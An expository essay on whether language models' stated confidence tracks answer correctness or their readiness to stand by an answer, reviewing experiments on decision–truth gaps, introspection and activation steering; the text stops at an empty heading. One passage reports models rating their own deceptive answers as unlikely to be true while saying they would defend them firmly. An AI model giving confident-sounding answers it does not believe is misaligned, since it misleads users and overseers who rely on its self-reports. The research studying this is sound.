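# What language models' self-reports measure: action tendencies or internal states

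## What a model's report about itself could be evidence of

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The assistants that companies build from them readily answer questions about themselves. A self-report is anything a model says about itself, such as a statement about its confidence, intentions, preferences or current state. Self-reports are easy to collect and require no access to the model's inner workings, but researchers disagree about what they measure.

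Suppose a library runs a question-answering service on such a model. A reader asks what year Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, and the model answers 1911. The software then prompts the model for its confidence, and the model gives 95%. The software releases any answer at 90% or above and sends the rest to a librarian, so the reader gets this answer straight away. The 95% is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbal confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, points out that users and downstream systems often treat this number as the probability that the answer is correct, and that many widely deployed models offer no other confidence measure. What is the 95% evidence of?

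The obvious reading is that the self-report describes how likely the answer is to be right. On this descriptive account, a self-report tracks its stated subject, and the library's rule makes sense.

Kumaran instead defends the action-tendency account, on which a self-report mainly tracks what the model is disposed to do next. The 95% then means roughly that the model will stand by 1911 if given the chance to withdraw. In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence tracked whether the model stood by its answer more closely than whether the answer was correct.

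The number may also have little to do with this particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) argue in *Strangers to Themselves* that a self-report repeats general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, probably picked up from text about AI assistants. On this generic account, the 95% would mean that assistants usually get questions about Nobel Prizes right, and another assistant would have given much the same figure.

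A report can also influence what the model does later, a possibility these accounts all leave out. Once the model has written "95%", the figure is part of the conversation from which the model computes everything it writes afterwards. It may later defend 1911 partly because the conversation includes its claim to be sure. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this within-session context priming and contrasts it with common-cause coupling, where some stable feature of the model shapes both the report and the behaviour. A report that primes behaviour can predict it very well, but only while the report remains in the conversation.

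To separate the possibilities, an experimenter has to change one thing and hold the others still. Applied to stated confidence, they predict the following.

| Account | Compare answers likely to be right with answers likely to be wrong, when the model is equally ready to keep both | Compare answers the model keeps with answers it withdraws, when both are equally likely to be right | Put the same question to a different model |
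|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Higher for the likely-right answers | No difference | Number moves with that model's own accuracy |
| Action-tendency | No difference | Higher for the answers it keeps | Number moves with that model's own readiness to stand by answers |
| Generic | Differs only as far as it would for any assistant | Differs only as far as it would for any assistant | Nearly the same number |
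| Priming | No prediction | Higher for the answers it keeps, but only while the number stays in view | No prediction |

Real experiments don't separate the accounts as cleanly as the table does. Models tend to withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones, so an answer's truth is correlated with the model's readiness to stand by it, and separating the two takes some work. A report can also fit more than one account. Kumaran grants that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance does, and claims only that it predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts correctness. For the table's last column, Blandfort and Pawar vary the model in two ways. They ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", and they check one model's answers against other models' behaviour. If a report is about the model that gave it, it should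 fit that model's behaviour best.

A readiness to act is itself an internal state, so this is not a dispute over whether self-reports reveal internal states or "merely" behaviour. If the model is set to stand by 1911 before anyone offers it the choice, something inside the model makes that so. Asking whether a report depends on internal states at all doesn't help either, because a model does all its computing over internal states, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. When a model labels a film review as positive, the label is a readout of those states, and nobody takes that for self-examination.

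A model's report about itself may track a different state from the one it names. Suppose a dashboard light labelled "low fuel" has been connected to the oil pressure by mistake. The light still depends on the state of the car, and a driver who knew about the wiring could use it to check the oil pressure, but one who trusted the label would stop for petrol with a full tank. Similarly, a number that tracks a model's readiness to stand by an answer would be a poor filter for the library's errors, but a decent forecast of whether the model will back down when a reader objects.

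### How researchers measure confidence and look inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and separate software picks one. After "The capital of France is", the token for Paris might get 0.92. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure a model's confidence without asking it. If the model puts 0.70 on the letter A in a multiple-choice test and 0.30 on the other letters together, its log-probability confidence in A is 0.70 (the name comes from the logarithms in which software usually stores these values). The model may then say it is 95% sure. That "95" is also a token, but the model produces it in a later step, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that the two numbers will agree.

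Log-probabilities are limited as a measure of confidence, partly because many services don't expose them. Kumaran also notes that when a model writes out long reasoning before answering, the uncertainty is spread over the whole reasoning text, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* discusses an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model itself and not just its instructions. When asked about their dispositions afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-taking, although the fine-tuning examples contained no such description.

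Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token of a text. For the single word "elephant", there are typically thousands of numbers at each of dozens of layers. No human can read these numbers directly, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property of the text from the activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that takes the activations for a sentence and returns the probability that the sentence is positive rather than negative. Probes make mistakes, and theirs averaged 73.1% accuracy across sentiment, ethics and factual truth. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

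Steering can test whether a model uses a representation to produce its output. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running and observes how the output changes. To find a direction for "tomato", one can record the activations after the request "Tell me about tomatoes" and subtract the average activations after the same request about other words. In an invented example from the sceptical essay, a model helping with someone's taxes might start talking about seasonal produce when this direction is added. Such experiments can test whether a model's report responds to an internal state that the experimenter put there.

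Scoring the reports requires measuring both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so nine in ten of the answers given 90% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong, but the library can still separate them perfectly by moving its threshold to 98.5%.

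The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. In symbols, with *s*₊ and *s*₋ for the two scores and ties counting half,

AUROC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ P(*s*₊ = *s*₋).

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence 95, 90 and 70, and two wrong ones with confidence 80 and 60. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 70 against 80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Rescaling the numbers without changing their order does not change the AUROC, so poor calibration cannot explain a poor AUROC.

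We can also test how well the same scores predict whether the model later keeps each answer. Suppose it keeps the answers scored 95, 90 and 80 and withdraws the other two. Every kept answer has a higher score than every withdrawn one, so the AUROC for keeping is 1. Kumaran calls the difference between the two AUROCs, here about 0.17, the decision–truth gap. A gap alone can't settle what the scores measure, because a model that stated its honest estimate of being right and then withdrew every answer below 75 would produce the same numbers.

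### Whether "introspection" is the right word

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have privileged access to their own mental states if they are better placed than anyone else to know them. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to go by your face or your words. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. Introspection is a report about an internal state that is accurate because the state itself caused the report. A model that says "I'm unsure" because assistants generally say so has not introspected, even if it happens to be unsure.

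That definition is close to the "lightweight" one from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the draft aloud several times, which the model cannot do, and they attributed the whole account to mimicry of human writers. Their second case involved sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. With the temperature set low, Gemini looked over its own replies, found them consistent and unadventurous, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting had shaped the report through its effect on the text.

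Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think a causal link between an internal state and a correct report of it is not enough for introspection. If someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, that person can correctly report whether they have a fever, but they learned it from the thermometer and not by introspecting. The paper would require a process more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. Its authors asked four GPT and Gemini models for "factual", "crazy" or plain sentences at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better than other models at judging the temperature used for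 their own sentences.

This is good evidence that those temperature reports came from reading the text, but weaker evidence about other reports. According to the sceptical essay, temperature affects how the software uses the model's output and is not part of the model, so the model would have to infer it. The same may not be true of confidence.

Singh and colleagues require more than privileged access. A trivial program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate and directly caused by the fact it reported, but the program would not represent its own states as states. Singh and colleagues concede that some philosophers hold a less demanding view, on which people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to know other people's. Comșa and Shanahan's definition is closer to this view.

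The philosopher Daria Zakharova makes the most thorough objection in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that introspection needs a subject who persists through it, and that a chat model has only a transcript, which it rereads at every turn. She adds that a person who feels hunger cannot sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's, but a model that judges its own sampling temperature from a page of text can make that kind of mistake, since another system might have written the page. She also argues that self-monitoring is too common in complex systems to count as introspection by itself.

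Even if Zakharova is right about all of it, the library doesn't need its model to be a subject. It needs the number to vary with something of interest, as a thermometer's reading does without any self-knowledge. Zakharova herself allows that a system could reliably report its internal states without introspecting. The sceptical essay makes a similar argument about self-description. A model asked whether it *would* say that Lincoln was the 14th president only has to work out whether he was. When a model writes lines for Spider-Man, his stated values will match his choices because both come from what the model has learned about him. The risk-taking models may work the same way, with one internal description of the assistant shaping both their gambles and how they describe themselves. The essay reports little sign of introspection there, but suggests that such reports could be quite useful for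 predicting what a model will choose.

Privileged access matters to an overseer because, as Song and colleagues point out, asking a model that lacks it is no different in practice from asking an outside evaluator. The results so far are mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey contrasts this with a study of grammar, in which models' stated judgments of sentences tracked their own token probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

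## Testing whether stated confidence follows correctness or the decision to stand by an answer

To find out whether the 95% in the library example follows correctness or the decision to stand by the answer, an experimenter needs to know how confident the model said it was, whether the answer was right, and whether the model stood by it when it could back out. Kumaran borrowed a design from animal research to collect all three. In the original design, a rodent smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right according to the stronger one. It then either waits for a reward that comes after an unpredictable delay, or leaves and starts a new trial. Researchers treat the waiting as the animal's confidence report because the animal can't state its confidence. A language model can, so researchers can compare its rating with its decision.

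The model first answers a multiple-choice question by giving only the number of the option. In a separate call, it sees the question and its own answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which Kumaran converts to numbers between 0.05 and 0.95. In another version, it gives a whole number from 0 to 100. In both versions, the model isn't told that it will be able to withdraw its answer. In a third call, it sees the question and answer again and chooses between committing, which sends the answer to a (fictitious) user, and abstaining, which replaces it with "I don't know."

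The third call does not include the rating, so the model cannot see it when deciding whether to stand by its answer. Any link between the rating and the decision must therefore come from the question, the answer and the model itself, rather than from priming.

Kumaran first ran the experiment on four models that answered without writing out any reasoning: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. Each model answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, with one right and three wrong options, and science and engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with ten options. This gave eight model–dataset pairs, with 2,000 questions in most of the SimpleQA pairs and 500 in the others.

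For comparison, Kumaran computed log-probability confidence from the probabilities of the option numbers when the model chose one. Raw probabilities tend to be too extreme, so the method divides the raw option scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If one of two options is 8 points ahead on the raw scores, its probability is 0.9997, and dividing the scores by 4 lowers it to 0.88. Kumaran chose the constant separately for each model and dataset, using other questions, to match confidence to accuracy as closely as possible.

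### The decision–truth gap

The decision–truth gap is a measure's AUROC for commitment minus its AUROC for correctness. A positive gap means the measure better predicts whether the model stands by its answer than whether the answer is correct.

Suppose the library's model answers six questions. It gets B and E wrong, and it withholds E and F.

| Answer | Correct? | Decision | Stated confidence | Log-probability confidence |
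|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Commits | 95 | 0.9 |
| B | Wrong | Commits | 90 | 0.4 |
| C | Right | Commits | 80 | 0.8 |
| D | Right | Commits | 60 | 0.7 |
| E | Wrong | Withholds | 50 | 0.3 |
| F | Right | Withholds | 30 | 0.6 |

Pairing each of the four right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. By stated confidence, A ranks above both wrong answers, C and D rank above only E, and F ranks above neither. The right answer ranks higher in four of the eight pairs, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.5, which is chance level. All four answers the model commits to have higher stated confidence than both answers it withholds, so the AUROC for commitment is 1.0. The gap, commitment minus correctness, is +0.5.

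Log-probability confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so it scores 1.0 for correctness. For commitment, it ranks one of the eight pairs the wrong way round, because the model commits to B at 0.4 but withholds F at 0.6. Its commitment score is therefore 0.875, and its gap is −0.125. A librarian who wants to catch the mistake in B would do better to check the log-probabilities here, because the stated confidence of 90 makes B look correct.

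### The gaps Kumaran found

Real models are less extreme than this. These are the measured gaps:

| Dataset | Model | Stated, ten labels | Stated, 0–100 | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
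| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

On the labelled scale, the gap is positive in all eight pairs, from +0.05 to +0.26, although the smallest is within sampling error of zero. On the 0–100 scale, the gap is clear in six pairs. In one of the other two, Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, the model gave a confidence of 100 over 98% of the time, so its ratings vary too little to predict much. The log-probability gap is close to zero in six pairs and clearly positive in two, both on SimpleQA. In every pair it is smaller than the gap on the labelled scale, typically by about 0.11.

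Log-probability confidence serves as a control for the possibility that any measurement taken from a model predicts the model's behavior better than it predicts what is true in the world. It also comes from inside the model, but it mostly predicts whether an answer is correct about as well as it predicts whether the model will stand by that answer.

The gap can come from either AUROC. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the labelled rating had an AUROC of 0.53 for correctness and 0.80 for commitment, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for log-probability confidence. For GPT-4o on the same questions, the 0–100 rating and log-probability confidence predicted commitment equally well (0.84), but the rating predicted correctness less well (0.60 compared with 0.74).

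Kumaran also compared ratings while holding fixed either correctness or the model's later decision about whether to stand by its answer, which comes close to the comparisons the rival accounts disagree about. Among answers alike in correctness, the later decision accounted for 11% to 48% of the variation in the labelled ratings, depending on the pair. Correctness accounted for at most 5% among answers with the same decision.

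When a statistical model used all three measures to predict correctness, only log-probability confidence explained 42% to 87% of the variation they jointly accounted for, while the stated ratings added a median of just 2%. For the decision, the measures shared much of the explained variation, as expected when models withhold wrong answers more often than right ones, but the better of the two ratings still added 16% to 64% of its own. An earlier paper by the same group, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found a similar pattern. In all four models it tested, stated confidence was worse than calibrated log-probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it independently helped to predict abstention.

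The wording of the final choice greatly affected how often models abstained but had only a small effect on the gap. The standard prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option, and adds "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers with this warning and 35% without it. The labelled ratings were the same in both cases because they came from the earlier step. Without the warning, the median gap was +0.16. An overseer can therefore use the ratings to predict which answers the model will give up first, but not whether it will keep a particular answer, since that depends on a prompt the model hasn't seen when it gives the rating.

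### An honest estimate with a cut-off also produces a gap

The gap doesn't establish that stated confidence measures readiness to commit. A model that honestly but inaccurately estimated its chance of being correct, and used a cut-off of 55 to decide whether to stand by an answer, would produce exactly the ratings and decisions in the table.

The rating would then predict the decision perfectly, but it may predict correctness less well because the model can have its facts wrong. If the cut-off were softer, so that the model sometimes kept a low-rated answer, the gap would be smaller. We should expect some gap whenever a graded estimate feeds into a yes-or-no choice.

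Kumaran therefore separates two possible make-ups of the rating. It could be a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer and nothing else. Or it could be the sum of that evidence and a readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. To tell them apart, one removes the evidence from the rating and looks at what is left. Nobody can observe the evidence directly, so Kumaran uses log-probability confidence as a stand-in, fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from it, and subtracts the prediction:

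remainder = stated confidence − (*a* + *b* × log-probability confidence).

For the six answers, the best-fitting line has *a* = 42.8 and *b* = 40.1. Answer B has a log-probability confidence of 0.4, so the line predicts a rating of about 59. The model gave 90, so the remainder is about +31. The remainders for A to F are +16.1, +31.2, +5.2, −10.8, −4.8 and −36.8.

We can now score the remainders like any other confidence measure. Only two of the eight right–wrong pairs are in the correct order (A and C above E), so the AUROC for correctness is 0.25. For commitment, seven of the eight kept–dropped pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.875. The exception is D, which the model keeps although its remainder is lower than E's. The part of stated confidence that remains after removing the evidence still predicts the decision very well, but it predicts correctness worse than chance.

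The same calculation on the labelled ratings in the real data gave a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness and 0.64 for commitment. The AUROC for commitment was above chance in all eight pairs, ranging from 0.54 to 0.77, while the AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58.

Kumaran also ran the regression the other way, removing stated confidence from log-probability confidence. The remainder predicted correctness with a median score of 0.69 and commitment with a median score of 0.63. So both remainders predict the decision to stand by an answer, and the one from stated confidence isn't reliably better at it. The measures differ in predicting correctness, where only log-probability confidence adds information that the other lacks.

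The size of the effect varies a lot between models. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's labelled rating kept about 90% of its above-chance power to predict the decision after the regression, while GPT-4o's kept 17%. Also subtracting correctness made little difference to either figure, and neither did a further correction for each question's difficulty, which Kumaran measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right.

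### What the residual test can and can't rule out

In several pairs the remainder scored below 0.5 for correctness, so answers with a higher remainder were more often wrong. Kumaran regards this reversal as evidence against the idea that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of the truth. But at least part of the reversal comes from the subtraction itself. The labelled scale has only ten values, so many of the answers to a set of 2,000 questions share a rating. Among answers with the same rating, subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence gives the lowest remainders to the answers with the highest log-probability confidence. Those answers tend to be right, so the remainder tends to rank wrong answers above them, whatever the rating measures.

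The clearest case is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly all the 0–100 ratings were 100. The remainder scored 0.215 for correctness, almost exactly 1 minus the 0.79 that log-probability confidence scored by itself. That remainder contained hardly any stated confidence. This problem affects the evidence for a reversal more than the main result. Ties also lower the commitment score, so they can't explain why the remainder of the labelled ratings still predicts decisions.

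The test has a more serious problem. Kumaran predicts that if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be pure noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision to stand by the answer. That is true if the noise affects only the rating. But if the model also bases its decision on the same noisy estimate, the noise will predict the decision and not correctness, which is the pattern that counts as evidence for a separate readiness to commit.

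Suppose the library's model answers the question about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize with 1903, the year of her first. It might both rate this answer 90% and commit to it because it mistakes 1903 for the right year. The mistaken belief would then explain the rating and the decision without any separate readiness to commit. In the experiment, both calls show the model the same question and answer, so a stable misjudgment of that answer would affect both responses.

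The residual test shows that the rating and the decision share something that log-probability confidence doesn't capture and that isn't a reliable guide to the truth. It could be a disposition to act or a mistaken opinion. Kumaran leaves some room for the second reading, granting that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even when it is only weakly related to the truth. Neither a disposition to act nor a mistaken opinion would stop the library from releasing 1903.

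### Reasoning models

Many current models write out their working before they answer. Kumaran repeated the experiment on four of these: Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning turned on. Kumaran kept the original two benchmarks and added two harder ones. SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions that the models had to answer in their own words. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% across the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark.

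The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 pairs, with a median of +0.16. It was about as large as in the models without reasoning, so the basic finding doesn't depend on unreasoned answers.

A reasoning model's uncertainty is hard to measure because the probability of the final answer token captures so little of it. For most of the multiple-choice sets, Kumaran instead cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the model's current answer, and used the probabilities at that point. On SuperGPQA, these probabilities predicted correctness barely better than chance (about 0.52), so Kumaran used the probabilities at the end of the reasoning, which scored 0.58.

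Log-probabilities were available for only seven of the sixteen pairs, and in four of those, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than log-probability confidence did. The gap was largest for Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, at 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for log-probability confidence. After Kumaran removed correctness and log-probability confidence from the ratings, they kept a median of 87% of their power to predict decisions. This is not strong support for the view that stated confidence follows the decision, because removing a poor measure of the evidence leaves most of the evidence in place. The adjusted ratings could predict decisions because they still contain much of what the model knows about the answer.

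Some of the link between the rating and the decision may come from text that both calls share. The model's written reasoning appears in the call that asks for the rating and in the call that asks for the decision, so the model can pick up any doubts in it ("this might also be option C") both times. An outside reader of the same reasoning could make similar predictions about the decision.

If a model answers directly and its probabilities are accessible, they are better than its stated confidence for filtering out errors. For a reasoning model, stated confidence may well be the best simple measure, even though it predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

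### How good the stand-in for evidence is

The residual test depends on how well log-probability confidence measures the evidence for an answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They gave models pictures and asked two-choice questions about them, such as which of two patches had more contrast. They controlled the strength of the evidence, from barely visible differences to obvious ones, and measured how far apart the model's raw scores for the two answers were.

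If this difference reflects the evidence available to the model on each picture, it should predict correctness even between pictures of equal difficulty, and it did. As the pictures get easier, the difference should also tend to grow for right answers and shrink for wrong ones, because a model that gets an easy picture wrong must have been misled and probably favored the wrong answer only slightly. Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern in the contrast task as the evidence got stronger.

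Kumaran and colleagues found these patterns in three perceptual tasks and one memory task. In complex visual reasoning, the difference still helped predict correctness, but the full set of patterns did not appear. This makes log-probability confidence a more credible stand-in on SimpleQA, which mostly tests recall, than on MMLU-Pro's ten-option science problems.

How well an answer's probability separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the prompt that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and computed the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence for the same answers scored 0.702, so which measure did better depended on the prompt.

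Kumaran's main experiment avoids the worst of this problem, which could otherwise have invalidated the comparison with stated confidence. It takes the probabilities from the prompt that produced the answer, and it uses multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang found that, for multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average, though by much more for one of their five models.

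### The decision is an answer to a prompt too

In this experiment, a model abstains by writing the letter B in reply to a question about its own answer. Nobody receives the answer, and the model loses nothing by withholding it. The decision is closer to a second judgment of the answer than to an action with consequences, particularly under the standard prompt, which tells the model to abstain unless it sees a "clearly correct answer". Rating how likely an answer is to be correct is similar to judging whether it is clearly correct, so we should expect the replies to agree to some extent.

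This weakens the case for calling the rating a report of an action tendency. The gap remains, though, because an honest opinion about correctness should also agree with correctness. A better test of whether ratings reveal what a model will do would use behaviour less like giving a rating, such as placing a bet or paying for a search. Kumaran offers evidence from inside the models that the coming decision is detectable before the abstention prompt appears, which at least suggests that the decision doesn't originate entirely with the prompt.

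Stated confidence also carries some information about whether an answer is correct. In the models without reasoning, the labelled rating scored between 0.53 and 0.65 for correctness, and the best result across all the models and prompts was 0.77. Stated confidence would hardly help the library at 0.53, but it would be worth using at 0.77 if someone had checked it on the library's own model and questions.

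### Plausibility as a rival explanation

If the rating and the decision depend on the same judgment of the answer, that judgment may be based on plausibility, meaning how well the answer fits the question, whether or not it is true. For example, 1903 is a plausible answer to the question about Curie, and "Lake Victoria" is not.

Kim and Kang tested this by choosing the answer themselves. They gave the model a question, filled in an answer where its own guess would normally go, and let it write only the probability. They didn't tell the model who had written the answer. Sometimes it was the benchmark's reference answer, and sometimes a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The experiment covered five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets.

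The models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than the other model's wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of cases and gave the wrong one more in 22%. Answers taken from unrelated questions received 0.18 on average, compared with 0.76 for plausible wrong answers and 0.82 for correct ones. These averages come from different sets of questions, but the gap between 0.18 and the other two averages is too large for that to matter much. The models rated answers that fit the question much higher than answers that didn't, but rated true answers only slightly higher than false ones that fit.

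Confidence also depended on how an answer was written. For questions from the trivia set, Kim and Kang supplied two correct versions of the same answer, the reference form and the first of the listed alternatives. The reference form, which the models themselves tended to use, received 0.114 more confidence. The less usual correct version received slightly less confidence than another model's wrong answer.

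Confidence also depended on which model had produced the answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. Since the model wasn't told which answer was its own, Kim and Kang suggest that it may have been agreeing with its own belief. This result doesn't clearly favor either account. The action-tendency account can explain it, because a model is most likely to stand by its own answer. But the model also produced that answer because it found it the most plausible, so plausibility predicts the same preference.

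Something similar happens when the claim comes from the prompt, not from anyone's answer to a question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that overconfidence often comes from suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim because someone has put it forward. In their example, a model is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. The two figures add up to 180%, so they can't both be consistent estimates of the truth. They make more sense as separate judgments that each year sounds plausible. The paper found more of this on claims where the models were less accurate, as one would expect if a model with little information relies on whatever the prompt contains.

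Plausibility would also explain much of what Kumaran observed. SimpleQA's wrong options included one that resembled the right answer, and the models chose it in 76% to 84% of their errors there. If stated confidence measures how well an answer fits the question, it should do badly on such errors. The labelled ratings did separate right from wrong answers less well on SimpleQA (0.53 to 0.59) than on MMLU-Pro (0.60 to 0.65). The model would then keep the lookalike because it still fits the question when the third call shows it again. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise describes stated confidence as a fresh evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, made after the model has answered.

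On this reading the descriptive account is partly right. The model does evaluate the answer, as the question asks, but by a standard that plausible errors can meet. Unlike the action-tendency account, this reading predicts that if a model has a reason to assert something it doesn't find plausible, its rating should follow the plausibility rather than the assertion. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It found that models producing deceptive answers could rate them as unlikely to be true while reporting that they would defend them firmly. Ordinary sincere answers are harder to test, because what a model finds plausible and what it is ready to stand by nearly always coincide. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change the model's reasons for keeping an answer before asking for the rating, while leaving the question and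 the answer unchanged.

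## Finding what inside the model produces a confidence report

Behaviour alone does not show whether a confidence rating reflects the model's opinion of its answer or its readiness to stand by that answer. When a model's activations are available, researchers can examine the computation behind the rating to find out where in the text it takes place and what information it uses.

This work relies on the fact that a model's activations at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In a typical confidence prompt, the question comes first, then the answer, then the request for a rating. The model's activations at the end of the answer therefore can't depend on the request.

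### When the model forms its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* compares two possibilities. The model might compute its confidence from the question and answer only at the last token of the prompt. Or it might compute its confidence by the end of the answer and retrieve it when asked. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, trivia questions and a ten-label confidence scale. The researchers intervened at the line break after the answer and at the prompt's final token, a colon after the word "Confidence". They used the token just after the line break as a control.

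They began by steering the model. To get a direction, they averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect peaked at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, while steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the control token had no effect. The effect at the line break is hard to explain if the model computes nothing about confidence until the colon.

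Steering shows that a change at the line break can affect the rating, but not that the model normally uses this token. Patching tests this with the model's own activations. The researchers first replaced the input values of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which removed the information about the answer. Ratings that had been high fell to the bottom label. The researchers then kept these averages in place and restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break partly recovered the original ratings, most strongly at layer 25, while restoring the control token recovered almost nothing. In the reverse experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced the line break's activations with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

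To test whether the line break holds information about confidence or only the content of the answer, to be evaluated later, the researchers copied the line-break activations from one trial (the donor) into another trial with a different question. Low-confidence donors lowered high ratings and high-confidence donors raised low ratings, and both changed the ratings more than donors with matching confidence did. If the token held only content, the disruption should have been about the same whatever the donor's confidence. The token therefore carries something about confidence that transfers between questions, though this could still be a judgment of plausibility or anything else that correlates with a high rating.

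The last experiment traced the information's path by blocking attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, for chosen pairs of tokens. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did, so the model does not compute the rating at the colon by drawing directly on the answer. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break also had no effect at first, but the long instructions had put over a hundred tokens between the two, and the information could have travelled through those. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. The information seems to go from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

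Information about the answer reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. With the long prompt, blocking all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read it. Tokens in the rating instructions may also read the answer, in which case the model would compute part of its confidence after the request arrives.

The experiments also leave some doubt about how automatic the process is. The model read answers it had produced in an earlier run, and the new prompt introduced each one as an answer "you previously provided". That wording might trigger an evaluation. So the experiments show that confidence begins to form before the model is asked for a rating, but not that it would form in an ordinary conversation.

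Effects again appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon when the scale was 0–100, and in a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. If the library's model works this way, its 95% for the Curie answer depends on a state it formed while reading "1911" and isn't a stock phrase. But another model reading the same answer might form much the same state, so this doesn't rule out the generic account.

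### What the stored state contains

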